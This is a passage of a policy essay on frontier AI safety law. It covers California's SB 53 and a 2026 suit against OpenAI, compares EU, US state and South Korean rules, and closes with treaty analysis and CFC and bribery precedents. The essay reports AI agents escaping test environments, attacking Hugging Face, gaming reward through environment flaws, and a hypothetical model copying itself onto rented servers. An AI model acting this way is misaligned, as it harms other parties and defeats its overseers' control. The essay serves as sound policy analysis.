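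State investigators also applied pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and other states had made their own requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution came from fear of lawsuits rather than fear of the models.

OpenAI also asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

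### California sues under older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California's laws. He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community), but not SB 53.

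Yet some of the allegations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own investigation provides some support for the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Axios reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their environment, and that some received rewards for it.

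The older laws probably suit the state better. Under SB 53, Bonta would have had to show that the policies OpenAI broke were part of its published framework, and could have won only money. He is instead asking for the profits from the alleged misconduct and an injunction that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

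The penalties are small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as violations, one per incident for each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

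Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure that counts losses of control OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

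### How much the four episodes can prove

All four episodes involve two companies, and both publish more about their failures than most of their competitors. When KQED wrote about the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed any escape from a test environment. Meta did so later. The others may have disclosed nothing because their models stayed contained, or because SB 53 did not require them to disclose an escape. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

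The episodes are good evidence that SB 53 allows a developer to withdraw a promise to pause, to release a model at its own highest danger level, and not to report an attack by its agents on another company if the state considers the harm too small. One example is enough to establish each point, unless a court later disagrees with the state.

These cases are poor evidence of what SB 53 prevents. A company that delayed a launch because its lawyers feared a breach of its framework would have little reason to announce it, so the public would not see such successes. It is also impossible to observe what OpenAI would have done about Astra without a legal duty to follow its framework. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest to testing that duty directly, but it has not led to a penalty or a ruling on how to read an ambiguous promise.

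## When a law can force a developer to stop

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary, so they do not show whether a government could have imposed them. A duty to halt is a legal obligation not to train, use or release a model, or to withdraw it, when a stated condition applies. It can come from a statutory ban, a regulator's order, a court injunction, or a developer's published promise that a law makes enforceable. The EU relies on orders and promises, while California, New York and Illinois rely almost entirely on promises, and the penalties for breaking them are small.

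### Four kinds of duty to halt

A statutory ban applies without a decision by any official. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. None of the four laws now contains such a ban, although New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating frontier models without registering.

A regulator's order binds a developer only after an official has learned of a danger and decided to act. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

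A developer's published promise to halt becomes a legal duty if the law requires the developer to keep it and the wording is clear enough to tell when it has been broken. One of METR's sample frameworks for the EU Code includes such wording: "Development or deployment proceeds only when risk is deemed acceptable". Signatories of the Code have to adopt this rule. The state acts would make the sentence enforceable if a company published it, but they do not require companies to do so.

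An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A developer that disobeyed one would be in contempt of court, which can lead to further fines or jail. But a judge will normally grant an injunction only if the developer has acted unlawfully or threatens to, so there must first be a ban, an enforceable promise or some other law for the developer to break.

A ban or a promise obliges the developer to hold the model back even if officials do nothing, while a developer that faces only a possible order or injunction can continue until one is issued.

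| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the statute | None on dangerous models | None | On unregistered developers only, at every stage | Same as New York |
| Regulator's order | After release; before release in urgent cases; disputed for training and internal use | None | None | None |
| Developer's promise | Training, internal use, release and after release, if the developer signed the Code | Any stage at which the framework promises to stop | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 |
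| Injunction | Not needed, as the Commission acts itself | Not in SB 53 | Not in the RAISE Act | Not in the state's AI act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

### Money or an injunction

None of the three state acts expressly lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a model. California's SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A neighbouring chapter, on labelling AI-generated content, has two provisions that SB 53 lacks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* lets government lawyers seek an injunction against a company that licenses another firm's AI system and breaks certain rules. It also treats each day of a provider's violation as a separate violation, at $5,000 a day.

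New York's omission of injunctions looks equally deliberate, since the version the State Assembly passed in June 2025 included them. The Illinois General Assembly also provided only for monetary penalties.

An attorney general could still use another law, as Bonta has done against OpenAI, because all three acts leave existing remedies intact. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois would need a statute as broad as California's Unfair Competition Law. In any of the three states, the developer would argue that the legislature made a penalty the only remedy for violating a framework.

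Injunctions were central to SB 1047. An earlier draft expressly let courts order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The version Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced this list with general wording that allowed any relief a court considered appropriate. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a careless developer whose model had not yet enabled a critical harm would have faced only an injunction. However, the final text also allowed penalties for lesser harms and imminent threats.

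SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer used to train or run a covered model, so developers would not have been the only ones able to stop a model.

### The day before a launch

Suppose it is March 2028, when all four laws apply in full. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year plans to launch a model tomorrow in Europe and the United States. It has signed the EU Code and registered in New York and Illinois. Under its framework, it will not release a model in the highest tier until the safeguards for that tier have passed testing. This evening's results put the model in the highest tier, and the safeguards need another 30 days. The company's own staff already use the model.

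In the EU, the company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It cannot honestly determine that without the safeguards, so it must postpone the launch. The same rule covers its staff's use of the model, which the company must restrict unless other measures make that risk acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list materially changed capabilities as a reason to reassess a whole framework, so the company may also have to review its other rules.

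In the three states, the company must postpone the launch only because its own framework requires it. If the framework were vaguer, the company could launch on schedule. It doesn't have to report the test result to any of the states that evening, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. The states might learn of the danger from the company's next summary of risks from internal use, which could be three months away. A worried safety employee could tell the attorney general of California or Illinois sooner, and the law would protect them from being fired for it.

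Now suppose management rewrites the framework that night so that a model in the highest tier needs only the filters that already work. Like the last-minute cut in the safety margin in the earlier example, this change would probably make the next morning's launch comply with all three state acts, provided the company followed its own update procedure.

Rewriting the framework would help a developer less in Europe. Signatories to the Code must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and it would be hard to argue that removing an unfinished safeguard meets that standard. Even if the new framework satisfied the Code, the Commission could still find a breach of Article 55.

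Under SB 1047, the rewrite would not have lifted the ban, and the Attorney General could have used the sudden change as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care.

Finally, suppose the company leaves its framework unchanged and launches the model anyway. It has clearly broken its promise, and each state can sue for a penalty. But the model stays on sale during the case and even after the state wins, unless a court grants an injunction under another law.

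The Commission could order the company to take the model off the EU market within days, if its disputed power to impose interim measures survives a legal challenge. It could also request a recall and fine the company for ignoring the request. The company could challenge these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, that court can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over the penalties, so it could cancel a fine or change its amount.

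### What the fines would cost

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The table compares that income with the largest fine for one violation, including the fines in the two texts that never took lasting effect. The figure for SB 1047 assumes the company spent $1 billion on computing power to train the model.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
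|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, later violation | $30 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 0.6% | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The EU figure is the 3% maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101*. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul conceded at the signing of the state's act that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning.

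One launch can break several rules. Suppose each state proves three violations: a broken framework, an incomplete transparency report and a misleading statement. California could collect $3 million. New York and Illinois could collect $7 million each if the courts treat the second and third as later violations. The total would be $17 million, or about three hours of the developer's revenue.

Whether a fine deters the launch depends on what the company gains by not waiting. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the probability that a government discovers the violation and wins its case, and *G* the gain. On purely financial grounds, the fine deters the company only if

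*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a delay of 30 days costs the company 5% of its revenue for that period, *G* is about $205 million. The three states could not deter the launch even if they were certain to win, because $17 million is less than a tenth of that. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the company thought the chance of having to pay was more than 14%. However, the Commission can impose a much smaller fine, and the company might expect it to.

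Companies also care about customers' trust, lawsuits from victims and the opinion of their own staff, so these sums understate the harm a violation does to a company. But the state penalties add almost nothing to that harm.

### The case for a statutory halt

Larger state fines would not deter the company that rewrote its framework the night before, because it probably had not broken any promise. A ban that applies regardless of the framework would close this gap.

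Fines also come too late for the harms these laws address. They work fairly well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but a pandemic started with a model's help could cost far more than $50 billion, and no payment could undo the deaths. The company also could not recall copies of the model's weights if it had published them. A halt before release at least leaves time to find out whether the danger is real.

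Opponents of a statutory halt object that it is unclear what it would forbid. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the original text gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. This exaggerates the attorney general's power, because the attorney general would have had to convince a judge. Courts also apply reasonableness standards in negligence cases, and SB 1047 listed factors for them to consider.

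But the objection has some force, because a court would have to judge a disaster that has not happened, whereas in most negligence cases it knows what went wrong. Even an honest developer might not be able to tell before a launch whether it would be legal.

A legislature could avoid this problem by forbidding any release that violates the developer's framework as it stood 60 days earlier, even if the company has changed it since. The company in the example would then have had to wait, and a judge would only have had to compare documents and dates. But companies would have a stronger reason to set high or vague thresholds from the start, so the rule would work only with minimum standards, such as those Gounardes has proposed for New York.

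Weak tests are a more serious difficulty. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the halts would be mistakes. If each halt cost $205 million, as in the example, stopping one dangerous release would cost about $640 million.

This would still be worthwhile if a dangerous release carried, say, a 10% chance of $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. So halts can be justified even when most of them are mistaken, if they are short and the disasters they prevent are large enough. But nobody knows the real error rates. A ban that relied on test results would also give companies a reason to test less, unless it prescribed the tests.

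The remaining worry is that a company that stops will lose ground to rivals that do not, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. But Anthropic objected to stopping alone, and a halt required by law would apply to its competitors too. The original RAISE Act covered any large developer's frontier model that was "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", so the ban would still have applied to a rival that trained its model elsewhere and sold it to New Yorkers. To escape, the rival would have had to stay out of New York altogether, which would be expensive for an American company but easy for a foreign laboratory with no customers there.

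## Whether matching national laws can do the work of a treaty

A state can order a halt, but a foreign laboratory that does no business there can ignore the order. Governments could close this gap with a treaty. So far they have passed national laws instead, which could also close it if similar laws together reached every developer.

A treaty on red lines would have to do five things:

- fix one line, so that the same model is illegal everywhere;
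- bind every state in which a company or the government develops frontier models;
- let each party verify that the others comply;
- provide a response when one of them does not;
- stop any party from changing the rule on its own.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty in which China and NATO members cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. The cap uses the same unit as the compute thresholds in existing laws, but the treaty would ban training above the cap, whereas those laws attach duties to it. Finke notes that AI would still improve under the cap because developers would find better training data and algorithms.

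### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) took effect on 22 January 2026, after Article 55 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2025 and California's SB 53 on 1 January 2026. Officials nevertheless described the Korean act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

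According to Cooley (2026), the Act's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the American states. Article 32, which contains the safety duties, covers a model only if it exceeds that threshold, uses the most advanced technology and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a system for managing safety incidents and send the results to the science minister.

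In August 2026 the ministry was still consulting on its draft, which would require a first report within 24 hours of discovering an incident and two more within 7 and 15 days of the first. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait until a working group had reviewed the Act, including its compute threshold. It also objected that the draft might count any violation of a fundamental right as an incident. Under the South Korean constitution, those rights include privacy and property. On that reading, a company might have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face to South Korean authorities but not to California's. The Act covers conduct abroad if it affects South Korea's market or users, according to Chambers and Partners.

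The fines under South Korea's AI law are very small for a large developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* gives the maximum as 30 million won, or about $21,000, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every 13 seconds. According to IAPP, the same maximum applies to a company that ignores the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

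China has no comprehensive AI law, but it has separate rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content (Linklaters). A developer that offers AI to the public must file information with the internet regulator about its risk management, human oversight, technical documentation and content moderation (Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*). Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI that affirms state support for developing the technology (Library of Congress' *China* (2026)) and covers ethics and risk monitoring (Caixin Global (2025)). None of these rules appears to require a frontier developer to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, or to withhold a model that crosses one. The filing duty does not seem to cover models that a company uses only internally.

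### The same model under different laws

The laws do not even cover the same models. In a data centre that performs 10^19 useful operations a second, a model in training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after 12 days, but would take 116 days to reach the 10^26 threshold in the frontier rules of South Korea, California, New York and Illinois. A model whose training stopped on day 58 would have used 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, while the other four sets of rules would not apply to it.

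Revenue makes a further difference, as these invented cases show.

| Training computation | Developer's yearly revenue | EU | South Korea | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Systemic-risk duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | No duties under Article 32 | No duties for this model |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 billion | Same | Safety duties, if the model meets the other two conditions | Full duties |
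| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Same | Same | No duty to have a framework |

Laws with the same threshold can also count operations differently. California and the South Korean draft both include fine-tuning, but the draft lets a company leave out computation that did not really improve the model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, half of which does not improve the model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 in California, above the threshold, but might be 9.5 × 10^25 in South Korea, below it.

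Legislatures could align these numbers without much trouble. They would then regulate the same models but still have no common red line, because each developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

Existing prohibitions give governments little more to align. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 127 of them in the EU and 19 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and none takes effect at a defined level of capability. Several governments address loss of control, but in different ways. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, New South Wales has limits on self-replication, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The EU Code has a procedure for deciding whether to proceed.

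### How the rules converge

A company subject to several laws has good reason to write one framework for all of them, which can make the laws stronger together. Suppose the company with the 10-point safety margin also publishes its EU Code framework as its California framework. California's Attorney General could then sue over a margin that the company adopted only to satisfy the EU. To avoid this, the company could give the EU a detailed framework and California a vaguer one.

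Legislatures also copy each other. According to ZwillGen, New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California, which reviews its definitions each year to keep them in line with federal and international usage. Copying also spreads mistakes, such as California's narrow definition of an incident. US states and the EU have copied less from each other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites research that found no direct EU counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

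Governments can also accept compliance with another government's equivalent rule in place of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance at least as strict as the state's standards, and a developer that follows them gets a safe harbour (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). But this provision covers only federal rules, so complying with the EU Code or the South Korean Act does not qualify a developer for the safe harbour.

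Finally, a company may apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. For example, companies that rebuilt their databases to comply with EU privacy law had little reason to maintain a second, laxer system for other countries.

Experts disagree about whether this will happen with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes one argument that it will not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

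Each argument is right about a different kind of safeguard. If a developer retrains a model so that it can no longer plan a cyberattack, Americans get the safer model too. But filters and customer checks are much easier to switch off outside Europe. OpenAI and other developers rely heavily on these safeguards, so a European rule that they satisfy this way may do little for people elsewhere.

### What falls outside the laws

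Most countries have no binding rules for frontier developers. Among the jurisdictions in the mapping study, only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess systemic risks. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted such duties but not enacted them. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit.

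This gap is small as long as nobody trains frontier models in those countries. According to the study's estimates, even France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere have not trained a model above 10^26 operations. But a developer could move there. To escape the laws of Europe and New York, it would have to give up its customers in both places or keep its most dangerous model for its own use. It might do the latter for a year or two if the model were speeding up its research. The move could be quick, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures Finke cites.

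Models that a company keeps for internal use are already hard to regulate, even if the company does not relocate. The European Commission's power over them is disputed, and California receives only summaries of the risks.

These laws exempt much of what governments do with AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's Act has a similar exemption, and SB 53 leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible future in which the United States and China each merge their AI companies into a national project. The exemptions would matter most in that case, because the most capable models would belong to the governments, and laws written for companies might not apply. A treaty could bind those governments, although their negotiators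 might insist on a military exemption there too.

### Checking on other governments

National regulators can check companies but have no right to check each other. The EU's AI Office can ask for the weights of an American model on the European market, but it cannot inspect a Chinese government data centre or make California's Attorney General explain why he has not sued. A government could therefore quietly stop enforcing a strict law without repealing it.

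A treaty could include a right to inspect. Researchers are developing methods to verify how much computation a training run used without revealing the model's weights, but no law in the mapping study requires developers to use these methods.

The response to a breach of a treaty might be weak. The usual options are sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto a resolution. Some researchers have proposed that governments hold keys to one another's AI data centres, so that any government could halt the others' work by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The EU can fine a company, which gives it much more power over the company than this treaty would give anyone over a state.

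A treaty would not bind its members forever either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally may not withdraw on its own. It can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these might be met if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how fast a rival could build a data centre. About 70% of agreements in a sample of 86 have longer notice periods.

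Four months' warning is still more than any national law gives other countries. New York agreed to remove its ban on unsafe deployment without having to consult anyone abroad, and Congress could override all three state acts at once.

### A race between two countries

A simple game shows why it matters whether countries can verify a ban. Countries A and B each choose either to build a model that a red line would forbid or to hold back. The payoffs are illustrative. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

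| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 1, although they would have had 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose both countries require developers to publish their frameworks and test results. Each government learns more about what the other's companies are doing, but none of the payoffs change. A builds whether it learns that B is holding back or building.

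A verified ban does change the payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors discover a secret violation early enough for the other country to start building too, which leaves both with 1. If B complies, A's expected payoff from cheating is

4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*.

If *q* is greater than one third, this is less than the 3 that A gets by complying. The treaty can therefore work without sanctions, even if inspectors miss many violations. If sanctions take another 2 points from a country that gets caught, *q* only has to be greater than one fifth. But A will comply only if it expects B to comply, because holding back while B builds is still the worst outcome for A. The inspections therefore have to convince each country that the other will comply.

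Matching national bans could deter open defection in this game without a treaty. If A publicly repealed its ban, B would repeal its own, and A would end up with 1 instead of 3. But a country with a long lead might expect to finish before its rival could respond. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Matching bans would also do little against secret violations, because neither government could inspect the other, so *q* would depend on spies and leaks.

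The case for a treaty also assumes that building alone is worth 4. If the model might well escape its own builder's control, the true payoff could be 2. A would then prefer to hold back as long as B did, and reliable disclosure could be enough to reassure both. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States and China agree to restrict new training runs after an AI system escapes and copies itself onto rented servers. Such an accident might convince both governments that winning the race is worth less than they had thought.

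### Whether a few jurisdictions are enough

Defenders of national laws can reply that a treaty would add little, because nearly every frontier developer is based in the United States or China or wants customers in Europe. If California, the EU and China each banned the same kind of model, hardly any company could build and sell one. National authorities would have to enforce a treaty anyway, and a treaty without the United States would be weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites the view that no international instrument can bind a federal government that considers control over its AI industry strategically essential.

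This argument works well for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California and sell in Europe, so identical bans in both places would restrict their products about as well as a treaty would. But neither place has such a ban today.

The argument is weaker for China. A Chinese developer with enough customers at home doesn't need the European or American market, so only Chinese law could stop it. The US government would be very unlikely to accept a strict limit on American companies without a way to check that China enforced its own, and the Chinese government would presumably want the same assurance.

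*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation as one of four institutions that reinforce each other. The others are an international AI agency, an agreement on AI chips and a US-led joint project to train frontier models. The agency could supply some of the assurance that national laws lack, and tracking chips would make it harder to secretly move a large training run to a country without rules.

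If a few jurisdictions are enough for matching laws to work, a treaty doesn't need many members at the start either. The United States, China and the EU could agree on a red line, then press other countries to join before any of those countries had a frontier developer.

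## Earlier technologies: national rules that came before treaties

Several well-known treaties began as one country's rule. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) nine years before the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited these chemicals worldwide. The United States also banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, making it a crime 20 years before other rich countries agreed to do the same, and gave up biological weapons shortly before a treaty prohibited them. But many countries have banned human cloning without agreeing on a worldwide treaty, and laboratory safety rules for genetic engineering also spread between countries without one.

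### Why a regulated company may want a treaty

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre explained how a national rule can lead to an international one in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), a study of American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries. A law that binds only domestic companies gives their foreign rivals an advantage, so the companies want those rivals to face the same rule. Environmental campaigners want this too, because they want to protect the resource everywhere. According to a summary from GIWPS, a Georgetown University institute, the two groups often join in pressing the government to threaten or impose economic restrictions on countries that resist the rule.

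Shrimp fishing is an example. In the late 1980s the United States began requiring shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape. American shrimpers had to pay for the device while competing with imports from boats that did not use it. In 1989 Congress barred shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection for turtles, and in 1996 governments in the Americas agreed on a convention to protect sea turtles.

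A treaty is not a company's only way out, however, and it is rarely the best one. Let *L* be the profit a company loses each year because its foreign rivals are free of the rule, and *C* the cost it would bear even if everyone obeyed. A treaty gives the company back only *L*, while repeal of the national rule gives back *L* + *C*. If a campaign for a treaty succeeds with probability *a*, and a campaign for repeal with probability *b*, the company should ask for a treaty only when

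*a* × *L* > *b* × (*L* + *C*).

Suppose *L* is $10 million, *C* is $2 million, and the company sees a 30% chance of a treaty and a 50% chance of repeal. Campaigning for repeal is then worth $6 million a year on average, and campaigning for a treaty $3 million. If politicians make clear that they will keep the rule, and the chance of repeal drops to 10%, campaigning for repeal is worth only $1.2 million, and the company should switch to the treaty campaign. The figures are invented and the calculation is not DeSombre's, but it shows that her mechanism works only if the national rule is both costly and hard to repeal.

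### CFCs: from the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Oregon soon banned CFCs in aerosols. In March 1978 three federal agencies banned them as aerosol propellants nationwide, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The ban took full effect in April 1979, with exemptions for products such as certain medical inhalers, as the reference publisher EBSCO notes.

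European governments rejected this approach, and companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that DuPont, the world's largest producer, and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. This figure probably overstates the disadvantage that DeSombre describes, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price. Factories therefore mostly served their own region, and a European producer could not easily take DuPont's American customers. The American share of the market must have shrunk largely because demand at home had collapsed. Some of that demand would have disappeared even without a ban, since consumers were already avoiding CFC sprays and the manufacturer Johnson Wax had announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs.

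After the ban, the companies resisted further regulation instead of asking for a treaty. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to regulate other uses of CFCs and eventually ban the chemicals altogether, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Alliance had good prospects in the early 1980s because the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider controls. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

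Governments had begun to negotiate without the companies' support. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on most CFC aerosols, which several of them had already banned. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which it had already adopted. Each side wanted the rest of the world to accept its own rule. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 that came out of the negotiations contained no limits on CFCs.

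Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than any model had predicted. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the director of the Alliance and a DuPont manager concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed.

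The timing suggests a revision to DeSombre's account. American producers had been under the aerosol ban for eight years without seeking a treaty, and the prospect of a much stricter national rule changed their position. DuPont preferred a treaty full of compromises to an American law that would phase out CFCs faster. It still cared about its rivals, and supported the Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

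DuPont also expected to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs. The two most common CFCs had become cheap bulk chemicals with poor margins, but DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. Only a few large companies could make them, and hardly any customer would buy them while CFCs remained legal and plentiful. If *N* is the profit from this new market, a treaty was worth *L* + *N* to DuPont, and repealing the aerosol ban could not have given it *N*. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between campaigners and companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

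Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* goes further and credits advances in alternatives that began long before the Protocol. DuPont's behaviour supports only part of this. Its scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but the company dropped the work because nobody would pay for them. Substitutes made a treaty affordable, but it took the threat of regulation to make them worth developing.

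In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. The treaty protected companies in member countries against competitors in non-member countries. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and under Article 16 the treaty could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had joined. The Senate approved it unanimously, and most of American industry supported it, according to the U.S. government.

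Developing countries had no companies that stood to gain. They argued that industrialised countries, which used more than 80% of all CFCs, had caused the problem. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed in London to set up a fund to help developing countries, and the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. All members of the United Nations have since joined. A coalition of campaigners and companies could bring the United States and Europe to an agreement, but extending it to countries with no such coalition took money.

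### Bribery: 20 years from a law to a treaty

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act fits DeSombre's mechanism better, although it is not an environmental law. Congress passed the Act in 1977, after the Watergate scandal, and made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Gutterman (2012) notes in *Easier Done Than Said* that about half the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. A company competing for a foreign contract did better by bribing whether or not its rivals bribed. The Act barred only American companies from doing this, so *L* was potentially large for exporters of aircraft, weapons and power plants.

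The companies first tried to weaken the law. In 1979 a White House task force estimated that it cost the country $1 billion a year in lost trade. In 1981 the Senate voted to soften it, with the support of the main business associations, but the House of Representatives did not agree. When Congress finally amended the Act in 1988, the companies got little of what they had asked for. Congress instead told the president to seek an international agreement through the OECD, and refused to let him suspend the ban on bribery if the talks failed.

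Gutterman attributes this resistance to the fact that politicians could not defend bribery in public. Many would have liked to help exporters, but no member of Congress wanted an election opponent to say that he had voted for bribery. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, gives more weight to the government's restraint. Prosecutors brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996 and usually settled them on mild terms, which made the law tolerable for business. The two explanations are compatible. Companies had reason to fear the law because a future government might enforce it, but not enough reason to make repeal their main priority.

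After 1988 they behaved as the inequality predicts. By 1994, nearly all the business associations that had lobbied against the Act supported an international agreement. In May 1998 the heads of 35 large corporations, including General Electric, Boeing and DuPont, wrote to the Senate to urge quick approval of the new treaty.

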